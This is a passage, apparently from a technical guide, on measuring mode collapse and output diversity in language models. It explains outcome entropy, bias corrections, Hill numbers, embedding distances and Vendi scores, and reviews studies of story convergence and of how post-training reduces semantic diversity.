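Strict entailment and lists of attributes may not match what a reader would call the same story. An evaluator can instead ask people whether pairs of outputs are equivalent for the purpose at hand, then train a classifier on their answers. The people labeling the pairs can ignore the bride's name and still distinguish a happy wedding from a forced one. D K and Hatzel's narrative judge is related, but it decides which of two stories is closer to a third.

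A classifier judges pairs, so the evaluator needs a rule for grouping the samples into classes. Small classification errors can then have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose all 20 stories end the same way, but the classifier wrongly separates 10% of equivalent pairs. If the rule compares each story with the first member of an existing class, about two stories will fail to match. If those two match each other, the estimated entropy is 0.33 nats, or 1.4 effective endings instead of one.

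The opposite error, matching two samples that differ, is worse under a rule that merges two groups whenever any pair of their members matches. If ten stories end in a wedding and ten end in a death, there are 100 pairs with one story from each group. If the classifier wrongly matches 5% of such pairs, independently of each other, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one wrong match merges the groups and the evaluator reports one ending instead of two.

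### Plot elements and the standard story

Assigning each story to a single class is sometimes too crude, because two stories can share most of their plot and differ at the end. The alternative is to record which events each story contains. The folklorist Vladimir Propp did this for Russian folk tales in 1928. He gave a symbol to each recurring type of event, such as a departure, a kidnapping, a rescue or a reward, and wrote each tale as a string of symbols.

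Measuring the share of stories that contain each element is more practical than using Propp's whole strings as classes. Long strings would rarely repeat exactly, so the entropy would be close to its maximum. The evaluator needs a list of elements in advance, unless the list is drawn from the stories themselves, as in Xu and colleagues' score for repeated plot developments.

#### Eleven thousand stories from one model

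The largest collection of evidence on converging plots comes from literary scholars. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. Each prompt asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" story from the country, such as a potential Norwegian one.

Most of the stories they read followed one plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town that faces a problem such as a drought, a developer or a loss of interest in its traditions. She organises a festival or other communal event, and the town recovers. In the American stories, she then usually decides to stay. The Norwegian stories add a forest spirit who gives a warning. Romance is almost absent, so an evaluator who looked only for weddings would have missed the shared plot.

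Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning "The Last Train", and 14 of those were "The Last Train Home". Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 were called "The Whispering Pines". Even if every title not accounted for was unique, the American set had at most 23 effective titles and the Norwegian set at most 15, out of a possible 50. The plots were evidently less varied than the titles, but calculating their outcome entropy would require a count rather than "most".

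The study has other limitations. The judgement about plots rests on close reading, mainly by one author, of the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories and a sample of the others. After about ten stories for each country, further stories added no new kinds of content. The article was still awaiting peer review when it appeared in July 2025. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity, and a prompt that names a nationality seems likely to encourage stories about tradition.

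The study also has no base model for comparison, so it can't show that post-training caused the convergence it documents. As a human comparison, Rettberg and Wigers mention Hallmark's American television films, which are known for their formula. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 of them found that in 40% the protagonist returns to the small town where she grew up. Even this deliberately repetitive genre may therefore vary more in that respect than the model's American stories.

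#### Narrators and newer models

The outcome used to sort samples can be an event in a story or the kind of author the story implies. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied implied authors in 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from a variety of perspectives.

All these results come from older models, so they don't show how varied the stories of the leading assistants of late 2026 are. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and gpt-4o-mini from 2024, and even the 2026 study by Springer and colleagues tested models released in 2024.

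### Classes that are too fine or too coarse

For the stories from gpt-4o-mini, the number of classes depends heavily on how broadly the evaluator defines them. Nearly all the American stories belong together if the class is "the protagonist revives a community", but they fall into several classes if the evaluator separates a festival from a community garden and a reopened railway station. Both counts are correct, though only the broader class reveals that the plots are alike.

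Very fine classes push every model's entropy towards the maximum, where a collapsed model looks the same as a varied one, and very coarse classes push it towards zero. An evaluator can check for both problems by applying the scheme to stories that ought to vary, such as human ones, and to rewrites of a single story. Entropy should be high for the first set and close to zero for the second.

The evaluator should also choose the classes before looking at the results, or derive them from a mix of both models' stories without knowing which model wrote each one. Someone who invents classes while reading the post-trained model's stories will tend to split weddings into many classes and put everything else under "other".

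### Errors and habits of the labeller

A labeller's mistakes can raise or lower the entropy. Scattered errors raise it by adding classes. If all 20 stories end in a wedding and the labeller gives two of them different wrong labels, the entropy is 0.39 nats instead of zero.

A labeller that favours one label lowers the entropy instead. Suppose a model writes stories with twenty equally likely endings, and the labeller answers "wedding" half the time regardless of the story and labels the rest correctly. The measured entropy is then 2.1 nats instead of 3.0, and the effective number of endings falls from 20 to 8. Language models used as labellers could easily have this bias, since they are post-trained too.

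The error may also differ between the models under comparison. A base model's output is more likely to drift from the story or stop making sense, and the labeller then has to guess, which can make the endings look more varied than they are. A length limit causes a related problem, because a story cut off at the limit has no ending to label. The evaluator should put unfinished and incoherent stories in their own classes, report the share of each, and exclude them when computing the entropy of the endings.

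Summaries introduce another source of error. Rettberg and Wigers used a sentiment classifier that could read only 512 tokens, so they had gpt-4o-mini summarize each story in 50 words. An evaluator who sorted such summaries by plot might miss unusual stories, because the model may have given them its usual plot when summarizing them.

The best check on a model's labels is to have two people label a random subset without seeing those labels. If they often disagree with each other, the classes are badly defined. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model's labels are wrong. An easier check is to repeat the labelling with an unrelated model, as *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* did with Qwen2.5-72B. The second model's labels supported the broad pattern of genres across the groups. But two models may agree because they learned the same mistakes from similar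 training.

### Why small samples read low

Even with perfect labels, entropy computed from each label's share of the samples is too low on average. For example, if you toss a fair coin twice, half the time both tosses land on the same side and the estimated entropy is zero. The rest of the time the estimate is 0.69 nats, which is the true value, so the average estimate is 0.35 nats, or half the true value.

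The Miller–Madow correction adds back the approximate size of the bias:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes in the sample and $k$ is the number of outputs. For the 17 weddings, two journeys and one death, the correction is $2/40$, or 0.05 nats. This raises the estimate from 0.52 to 0.57 nats and the effective number of endings from 1.7 to 1.8.

The Miller–Madow correction is too small when the sample misses many classes. If a model has 100 equally likely endings, its outcome entropy is 4.6 nats, but the uncorrected estimate from 20 stories averages about 2.9. The correction raises this only to 3.3.

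A set of samples can miss some classes even when there are only a few. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common class is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With ten samples, the rarest class should appear less than once on average if there are more than four classes. With 20 samples, this happens if there are more than seven.

The bias is larger for the more varied model, so a small sample tends to hide mode collapse. If the base model has 100 equally likely endings and the post-trained model has one, the true entropy gap is 4.6 nats, but 20 stories from each show a gap of only 2.9. Comparing models at equal sample sizes is necessary, because otherwise the model with more samples tends to look more varied, but it doesn't remove this effect.

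#### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing method uses the number of classes that appear exactly once, $f_1$, to estimate the share of the model's outputs that belong to classes already in the sample:

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{k}$$

In the wedding example, only one ending, the death, appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 95%. About one new story in twenty should end in a way that the sample doesn't contain. The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to scale down the observed shares and gives extra weight to rare classes, which a sample could easily have missed. Its entropy estimate here is 0.66 nats, or 1.9 effective endings.

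McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on five post-trained models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing estimates from 10 answers with a reference value from 100. On biomedical questions, which often have several acceptable answers, the mean squared error of the uncorrected estimate ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models. The Chao–Shen estimator reduced this to between 0.96 and 1.31, and their own version, which also uses the entailment probabilities between answers, to between 0.69 and 0.83. On a set of questions with single correct answers, the uncorrected error was much smaller, at 0.09 to 0.68. The reference value probably underestimates the entropy too, since 100 answers can also miss classes.

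Corrections of this kind amplify the effect of labelling errors. In the earlier example of 20 wedding stories, two of which received different wrong labels, the uncorrected entropy is 0.39 nats. The Chao–Shen estimator raises it to 0.63 because it treats the two wrong labels as evidence of unseen endings. The evaluator should reread every story that is the only one in its class before applying a correction.

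### The number of endings and their evenness

Entropy combines two properties, the number of different outcomes and how evenly the outputs are spread over them. A model can gain in one and lose in the other. Ecologists separate the two with a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers:

$$N_\alpha = \Big( \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A higher order $\alpha$ gives more weight to common outcomes. At order 0, the formula counts the outcomes and ignores their shares. As the order approaches 1, the formula gives the exponential of the entropy. At order 2, it gives the inverse of the probability that two random outputs share an outcome. As the order grows without limit, only the most common outcome matters. The table applies these measures to four imaginary sets of 20 stories.

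| Stories per ending | Number of endings | Effective number, order 1 | Effective number, order 2 | Inverse of the largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10, 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10, and ten endings once each | 11 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The set with 17 weddings has more endings than the set split evenly between two, but it is less varied by every other measure. The ranking of the last two sets reverses between order 1 and order 2. A reader who sees only a few stories from each model would notice the dominant ending in the last set, while someone collecting plot ideas might prefer that set for its ten rare endings.

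Real models can show such reversals. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds, a 13,000-word sample of its text contained 24% fewer different words than before, but the effective number of words at order 2 had risen by a factor of about 1.9 because the most common words had become less dominant. The experiment measured vocabulary, but the same arithmetic applies to story endings. Srivastava recommends reporting the effective number at several orders, along with the sample size and a separate measure of quality.

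The order-2 measure has a practical advantage for small samples. The share of matching pairs,

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two stories end the same way, however many endings the sample missed. In the wedding example, 274 of 380 ordered pairs match, or 72%. Taking the inverse or the logarithm brings back some bias, so the evaluator should compare the shares themselves. The calculation also needs only a judgement about each pair of stories, which means a trained judge of equivalence can supply it without any rule for forming classes.

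## Measuring distances between samples with embeddings

Sorting stories by their endings shows only whether two stories belong in the same group. With embeddings, the angle between two stories' vectors indicates how much they differ. The evaluator needs no list of endings, and two stories that share most of their plot should be closer than two that share nothing. But the distances have no fixed scale, and two versions of the same story can be surprisingly far apart. The evaluator therefore has to measure sets of texts whose diversity is already known before interpreting the results.

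### From texts to distances

1. Draw the same number of outputs for each prompt from every model under comparison.
2. Run each output through the encoder and scale its vector to length 1.
3. For each prompt, compute the cosine distance between every pair of outputs.
4. Summarise the distances for each prompt, then average the summaries over prompts.

For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the cosine distance is

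$$d(u, v) = 1 - u \cdot v$$

The product $u \cdot v$ is the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Twenty stories give 190 pairs, but the distances between them are not independent. Each story belongs to 19 pairs, so one odd story affects a tenth of the distances. The evaluator should therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling stories and prompts instead of pairs. In their study of models talking to each other, Kong and colleagues found that the standard error of the mean distance between conversations was about 0.066 with three conversations per model and 0.033 with six.

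### What the mean distance hides

The simplest summary is the mean distance over all pairs of samples, but this mean can be the same for a model that writes many slightly different stories and a model that repeats two stories.

Suppose one model writes 16 different stories, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8, so the mean distance is 0.2. A second model writes only two different stories, eight copies of each, and the two have a similarity of 0.625. Of its 120 pairs, 56 are copies of the same story, with a distance of 0, and 64 are different stories, with a distance of 0.375, so the mean distance is also 0.2.

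In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) found that average dissimilarity ranked one molecule-generating program among the most diverse, even though its output included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Their own measure ranked the same program as the least diverse.

A quick way to check for such clusters is to average the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. In the example, this average is 0.2 for the model with 16 stories and zero for the model with two. It would also be zero for a model that wrote eight different stories twice each, so it detects duplicates but doesn't show how many different stories there are.

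### The Vendi score

The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct samples. For $n$ texts, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of their pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

With cosine similarities, each eigenvalue is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of $n$ perpendicular directions. The shares add up to 1, so their entropy can be calculated in the same way as for probabilities. If all the texts are identical, one direction has the entire share and the score is 1. If every pair of vectors is perpendicular, the score is $n$.

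For the 16 stories with a similarity of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is

$$\frac{1 + 15 \times 0.8}{16} = 0.8125$$

and the other fifteen are $0.2/16 = 0.0125$ each. The entropy is 0.99 nats and the score is 2.7. The model with two stories has the same largest eigenvalue, but the remaining 0.1875 all lies along one direction. Its entropy is 0.48 nats and its score is 1.6. The Vendi score therefore separates the two models that the mean distance could not.

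The score also connects embeddings with the outcome entropy. If the evaluator sets the similarity to 1 for two stories with the same ending and 0 otherwise, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of stories with one of the endings. The 20 stories, of which 17 end with a wedding, two with a journey and one with a death, then score 1.7, their effective number of endings.

Friedman and Dieng used a similar link to measure mode collapse in two image generators. Both covered all 1,000 classes of a set of digit images but scored only 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the real images. Their effective numbers of classes were 921 and 949, so uneven coverage explains only part of the shortfall. Ambiguous images may explain some of the rest, because the similarities came from a classifier's probabilities for each class, and such images would lower the score even without a loss of variety.

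#### Reading the score

The score depends on how similar the embeddings are, so a score of 2.7 doesn't mean that the 16 stories have 2.7 plots. Two texts count as completely distinct only if their vectors are perpendicular, and two stories for the same prompt may never come close to that. If every pair in the example had a similarity of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the score would be 9.1. Friedman and Dieng warn that a similarity function can be so sensitive that every set looks diverse, or so insensitive that none does.

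The score also depends on the number of texts. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.8, the score rises from 2.7 for 16 texts to 4.1 for 100. Dividing by the number of texts, as some studies do, overcorrects, and the result falls from 0.17 to 0.04. The evaluator should compare sets of the same size, or repeatedly draw subsets of the smaller set's size from the larger set and average their scores.

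*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so an evaluator can choose how much weight small eigenvalues get. At order 2, the model with 16 stories scores 1.51 and the model with two stories scores 1.44. The difference nearly disappears because order 2 gives little weight to the 15 small eigenvalues. Order 1, the original version, is better at detecting this kind of repetition.

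The similarities can come from sources other than embeddings, as long as their matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities always meet this condition, but pairwise ratings from people or a language model may not, and the entropy is then undefined.

### Clusters and how many to look for

Clustering uses the distances to group samples into classes, and the evaluator can then compute an entropy over the clusters. In k-means, a common method, the evaluator picks a number of clusters $k$. The program assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The method returns $k$ clusters even if all the stories are alike.

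Kong and colleagues chose the number of clusters, $k$, with the silhouette score, which compares each text's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. For each model, they tried every $k$ from 2 to 10, with 30 random starting points for each. Among the solutions within 0.005 of the best score, they discarded those with very small clusters and took the smallest remaining $k$, after checking that different starting points gave similar clusters.

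This is a careful way to look for structure, but it can't detect a complete collapse. The silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so the method would split a model's outputs into two even if they all told the same story. Discarding solutions with very small clusters could also hide rare endings.

The number of clusters also doesn't measure how different the clusters are. In Kong and colleagues' data, the average distance between cluster centres was only 0.16. Text from Phi-4 formed two clusters, one marked by words such as "clarity" and "context" and the other by words such as "feedback" and "learning". Two clusters of stories might likewise differ only in tone.

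To compare a base model with its post-trained version, an evaluator should pool both models' outputs for a prompt, cluster them once, and compute each model's entropy over the shared clusters. If the outputs were clustered separately, the two entropies would be computed over different sets of classes. Repeating the analysis with several values of $k$ shows whether the result depends on $k$, and reading a few stories from each cluster shows what the stories in that cluster have in common.

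### What to embed

The encoder determines which differences between samples affect the measured distance. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested diversity measures on Wikipedia sentences from known topics in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. When they used an encoder trained to recognise writing style, the measures no longer tracked the variety of topics. Results also varied between encoders designed to capture meaning, so a finding is more convincing if it holds for two unrelated ones.

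Encoders also have a maximum input length. If the software cuts off the rest of a long story, the ending never affects the vector.

The embedding of a whole story mixes its ending with everything else in it. If a model varies the setting, characters and tone but ends every story with a wedding, the distances between embeddings may remain large. The same dilution hides a loss of variety in endings when measuring token entropy, but with embeddings it depends on what the encoder responds to rather than on the number of tokens.

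Embedding only the last few paragraphs gives the ending more weight, but those paragraphs still contain names and places, and the wedding may happen before them. Embedding a one-sentence summary of each ending, without names, removes most differences in style and length. However, the model that writes the summaries may leave out what makes an ending unusual. If the summaries all follow one template, their shared wording may also bring their embeddings closer together.

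### Why raw distances are hard to interpret

#### No natural zero

The distance between two texts with the same content is usually well above zero. Kong and colleagues sorted about 104,000 conversation messages into 20 topics, using only the words in each message, and then compared the messages' embeddings. Messages on the same topic were 0.41 apart on average and messages on different topics were 0.68 apart, which gives a rough idea of the scale. A reader who expected distances near zero within a topic would mistake 0.41 for a large difference.

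Euclidean distance makes this worse. For vectors of length 1, it equals $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the cosine distance. The averages of 0.41 and 0.68 become roughly 0.91 and 1.16, which look more alike, and even a cosine distance of 0.05 becomes 0.32. The March 2023 post used Euclidean distances, which may be part of why similar completions came out far apart and the attempt was abandoned.

#### Length

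Long texts can end up with similar vectors because their differences average out. When a text is too long for the encoder, Kong and colleagues split it into chunks, embed each chunk and average the vectors. Suppose every passage has a similarity of 0.4 to every other passage, whether or not they come from the same story. Single passages are then 0.6 apart. If each story's vector is the average of ten passages, the similarity between two stories is

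$$\frac{0.4}{(1 + 9 \times 0.4)/10} \approx 0.87$$

and the distance falls to 0.13, even though the content is no less varied. An encoder that reads the whole story at once may have the same problem, since it also has to fit everything into one vector.

Kong and colleagues found smaller distances for longer passages in Reddit discussions. Passages of 100 tokens from the same stretch of a discussion were 0.65 apart on average. Passages of 200 tokens were on average 0.51 from the opening passage of their discussion, although most of them came from much later in it. The two averages cover different kinds of pairs, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

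An evaluator can check for this effect by cutting the same stories to several lengths and embedding them again. If the distances shrink as the stories get longer, a fair comparison between models requires outputs of about equal length.

#### Names and style

Changing the names or tone of a story can also move its vector. To measure the effect of names, the evaluator can change only the names in a story and compute the distance from the original, then do the same with only the ending changed. If the new names move the vector as far as the new ending does, distance is a poor measure of how much the endings of two stories differ.

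Style can distort the comparison between models in either direction. If a post-trained model writes everything in the same polished tone, the distances between its samples may be small even though the plots vary. A base model may continue a story prompt with a review or a forum post, and this mixture of formats will increase the distances between its samples.

### When nonsense raises the distance

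Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score, because the score depends only on how much the samples differ. They recommend reporting it alongside a measure of quality.

Kong and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Qwen-7B for diversity in conversations with copies of itself. At each turn, the model produced six candidate replies, and the training rewarded those furthest in meaning from the last two rounds, the opening rounds and what the other copies had just written. The training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

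The mean distance between independent runs rose by 0.26. None of the other interventions, including changes to the temperature, the prompts and the mix of models, increased it significantly. But the transcripts showed that each run had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text. The runs were far apart because each repeated something different. One kept producing variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, while another kept returning to the word "mathematical".

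Two other measurements showed that the model had changed abruptly near the start and explored little after that. The runs soon stopped adding new words, whereas the vocabulary of the untrained model kept growing. Within each run, the distance from the first ten rounds rose by 0.40 compared with the untrained model. When Kong and colleagues measured from rounds 11 to 20 instead, the increase was only 0.09 and no longer significant.

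Incoherent text can also lower the distance, as the same study's runs at a temperature of 2 suggest. Those runs may have drawn words from the whole vocabulary, which would make their averaged vectors similar. Because incoherent text can raise or lower the distance, the evaluator should again set incoherent outputs aside and report their share, then draw equal-sized sets from the rest.

*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) includes a quality score for each item in the measure. This penalises nonsense, but a change in the combined number could come from either quality or variety. Reporting the two separately makes mode collapse easier to diagnose.

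### Calibrating the distances

An evaluator can give the distances a scale by measuring three sets of texts whose variety is known. Paraphrases of one story provide a floor, human stories for the same prompt provide a reference, and unrelated stories provide a ceiling. All three should match the model's outputs in length and number and go through the same encoder. The evaluator can then rescale the mean distance $d$:

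$$r = \frac{d - d_{\text{floor}}}{d_{\text{ceiling}} - d_{\text{floor}}}$$

The table shows how this might look, with invented distances.

| Set of stories | Mean distance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one story | 0.12 | 0 |
| Post-trained model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Human writers, same prompt | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated stories | 0.65 | 1 |

The post-trained model's distance of 0.25 is hard to interpret without the other sets for comparison. Its outputs vary much less than those of the base model or the human writers, but more than they would if they differed only in wording.

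The floor, meaning the mean distance between paraphrases of one story, depends on what the evaluator wants to ignore. An evaluator studying endings should use paraphrases that keep the ending and change everything else, including the names, the setting and the narrator. If the mean distance between these paraphrases is close to the mean distance between the human stories, the encoder can't show whether a model's endings have become less varied. Labels or one-sentence summaries of the endings would work better. It also helps to paraphrase several stories, because some may be easier to vary than others.

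Each human story should come from a different writer, just as each model sample comes from an independent run. Human stories written for many unrelated prompts can set the ceiling.

Kong and colleagues used this kind of human reference to measure variety within a discussion. They gave six questions from Reddit to groups of three model copies and compared 20,000 tokens of the models' conversation with 20,000 tokens of human replies. They cut the text into 100-token passages and measured the variety in sets of 20. The average distance between passages was 0.65 for the human text and 0.38 for the models' text. The Vendi scores corresponded to about 11 distinct passages out of 20 for people and 5 for the models.

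Part of this gap could exist because the Reddit discussions had more participants than there were model copies. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference in Vendi score from about 6.3 passages to 4.5. The adjusted difference is still considerably uncertain because there were only six questions, and its interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 passages.

The evaluator can also test the measure by adding a known amount of collapse to the human stories. They replace a tenth of the stories with paraphrases of one story, then a quarter, then half, and compute the measure each time. If the measure barely changes until half the stories are paraphrases of one story, a small difference between two models' scores is no evidence that the models are equally varied.

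### Tests of the measures

A calibrated measure can still respond to the wrong differences, so researchers have compared embedding measures with human judgements of content and with texts of known diversity. Su and colleagues explain that human ratings are hard to use for this because people find it difficult to judge how diverse a set of texts is, can be influenced by the texts' quality, and can only handle small sets. Tevet and Berant's test avoided some of these problems by having people write the sets instead of rating them.

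#### Judgements of individual pairs

Judging how similar two texts are is easier than judging a whole set. Kong and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate 200 pairs of conversation excerpts for similarity in meaning, from 1 to 5. Neither judge was given the embedding distances or the name of the model that had written the text. The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a lower rating.

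These correlations are strong, but they don't test the distances against human judgement, and two language models may share the encoder's blind spots. The sample also combined text from five models. About 80% of all possible pairs joined excerpts from different models, so much of the correlation could reflect differences between the models. Measuring collapse requires accurate distances between samples from a single model, where the differences are smaller.

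#### Sets of known variety

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 texts that they had constructed themselves. They changed one of three properties at a time:

- variety, the number of topics in the set
- balance, how evenly the texts are spread over the topics
- disparity, how different the topics are from each other

For each property, they built five sets in increasing order of diversity and checked whether a measure ranked them correctly. They used artificial vectors and Wikipedia sentences, whose topics came from Wikipedia's categories. In a manual check, about 18% of the sentences didn't match their topic.

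The mean distance, the most widely used of these measures, did well on the artificial vectors, but its average rank correlation with the correct order was about half as high on the real sentences. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 on the sentences. Graph Entropy, a measure based on a network of the texts, had the best result, at 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean distance at all and recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score at order 1.

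The advice fits the example of the two stories with eight copies each, but how well it holds depends on the encoder. The mean distance measured both variety and balance poorly with the main encoder and reasonably well with a second. With a third, it measured balance well but variety poorly. The test used very large sets of single sentences, so its results may not apply to sets of 20 or 100 whole stories.

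None of the 21 measures responded to only one property. A lower score could therefore mean that a model has fewer endings, that one ending has become dominant, or that the endings have become more alike. If 17 of 20 stories end in a wedding, the main loss is in balance, for which Su and colleagues again recommend Graph Entropy. They tested only whether each measure ranked the sets correctly, not whether a reader would notice a given difference in score.

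### Similarity within and between models

Researchers can also use embeddings to test whether different models have collapsed onto the same content. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how similar models' answers to open-ended questions are. Intra-model repetition is the mean cosine similarity between one model's responses to a prompt, and inter-model homogeneity is the mean similarity between different models' responses to the same prompt. If inter-model homogeneity is high, a user who switches models to get new ideas will gain little.

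Schapiro and colleagues tested six post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. In one task, the models had to list ten words as different in meaning as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its answers, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three families. In two other tasks, the models had to come up with unusual uses for everyday objects and with game-show challenges, and these responses were long enough to compare by embedding.

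To increase variety, the study then amplified the weights that were more important for creative prompts than for ordinary ones. This lowered repetition within models by 2.4% for the unusual uses and 5.5% for the game-show challenges, and similarity between models by 3.3% and 6.3%, respectively.

Such percentages are hard to judge because similarity has no natural zero. If the original similarity were 0.80, a 5.5% fall would bring it to about 0.756. The corresponding distance would rise from 0.20 to 0.244, or by 22%. Without a floor and a ceiling, neither percentage shows how much of the missing variety returned. The word task has a similar problem. Schapiro and colleagues report that entropy over the vocabulary rose by 0.59 nats, or 10%, but the effective number of words grew by about 80%.

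The study also collected ratings from 720 people, which didn't match the embedding results. A competing method, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, reduced repetition among the unusual uses by 6.6%, more than the weight changes did. But only the weight changes reliably made the responses seem more original and surprising to the raters. Responses can therefore move further apart in the embeddings without seeming more original. The ratings don't show which method produced the more varied set, because the raters judged one response at a time and couldn't penalise a model for repeating a good idea.

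## What studies find when they apply both kinds of measure

Post-training can make a model's wording more varied but its content less varied. After post-training, the Olmo 3 models' stories repeated far fewer word sequences, but the stories' embeddings were much closer together. Word-sequence repetition is a different measure from token entropy, however. A study that compared token entropy with embedding distance found that the two usually rise and fall together. It also found that, at the same token entropy, a post-trained model's outputs tend to be more alike than a base model's.

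### Wording and meaning in Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studpeed 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, from which the others were trained. Three are successive stages of Think, which reasons before it answers, and three are successive stages of Instruct, which answers directly. Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning.

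The 15 tasks included summaries, code, maths, contested questions and stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed Think's reasoning before measuring, so its results cover only its final answers.

They measured diversity of wording by counting distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive words) for $n$ from one to five, then dividing by the number expected from random draws, so a higher value means less repetition. For diversity of meaning, they used the mean cosine distance between embeddings. The table gives the results for stories, along with the Vendi score, which has a maximum of 16.

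| Model | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.540 | 6.9 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.240 | 2.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.83 | 0.205 | 2.6 |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.199 | 2.6 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.276 | 3.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.80 | 0.225 | 2.8 |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.202 | 2.6 |

Post-training more than tripled the variety of the stories as measured by n-grams, but reduced it as measured by embedding distance. The Vendi score also fell, though this isn't independent confirmation because the score uses the same embeddings.

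Both final models had a lower embedding distance than the base model on all 15 tasks. N-gram diversity rose on ten tasks and fell on the other five (two maths, two coding and one news summary task). The collapse on those five tasks was therefore both lexical and semantic, although the study describes it as only semantic.

#### Why n-gram diversity rose

Some of the rise probably comes from repetition within the base model's stories. The measure pools all 16 outputs for a prompt, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers the value just as a phrase shared by many stories does. A value as low as 0.23 means that even long sequences recurred often. Stories with such different embeddings are unlikely to share many five-word sequences, so most likely some stories repeated the same text in a loop. Three of the ten davinci completions in the March 2023 post did the same at a temperature of 0.3.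 If post-training mainly stopped the loops, the higher value is weak evidence of how much the wording varies between stories.

N-gram diversity also differs from token entropy because it counts sequences in finished texts. Even if a model's branching factor is only 1.2, nearly four out of five sequences of five tokens may include at least one even choice between two tokens, so two samples would soon stop sharing exact sequences.

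Karouzos and colleagues did not measure token entropy. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning and DPO both lowered the branching factor on stories in the previous generation, OLMo-2. If Olmo 3 behaves the same way, its token entropy fell along with its embedding diversity, while its n-gram diversity rose. The Karouzos study is therefore good evidence that a measure of wording can miss a loss of semantic diversity, but only indirect evidence that token entropy can.

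#### What may distort the distances

The embedding distances have weaknesses too. The encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, reads only the first 384 tokens of a text by default, and the stories averaged about 700 words across the models. If the researchers kept that setting, many endings had no effect on the distances, and the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 would show only that the stories begin alike.

Some of the base model's outputs may also not have been stories, which would increase its distances. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the differences in diversity, but their analysis compares average lengths and distances across tasks, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length when two models perform the same task.

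### Which stage removed the diversity

The next table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On stories, fine-tuning removed 56% of the base model's distance in Think and 49% in Instruct, which was most of the loss in both. DPO removed another 6% and 9%.

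Earlier studies attributed collapse to different training stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO in story writing, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, and Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed collapse in reasoning to fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data help determine which stage causes collapse. Think's 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

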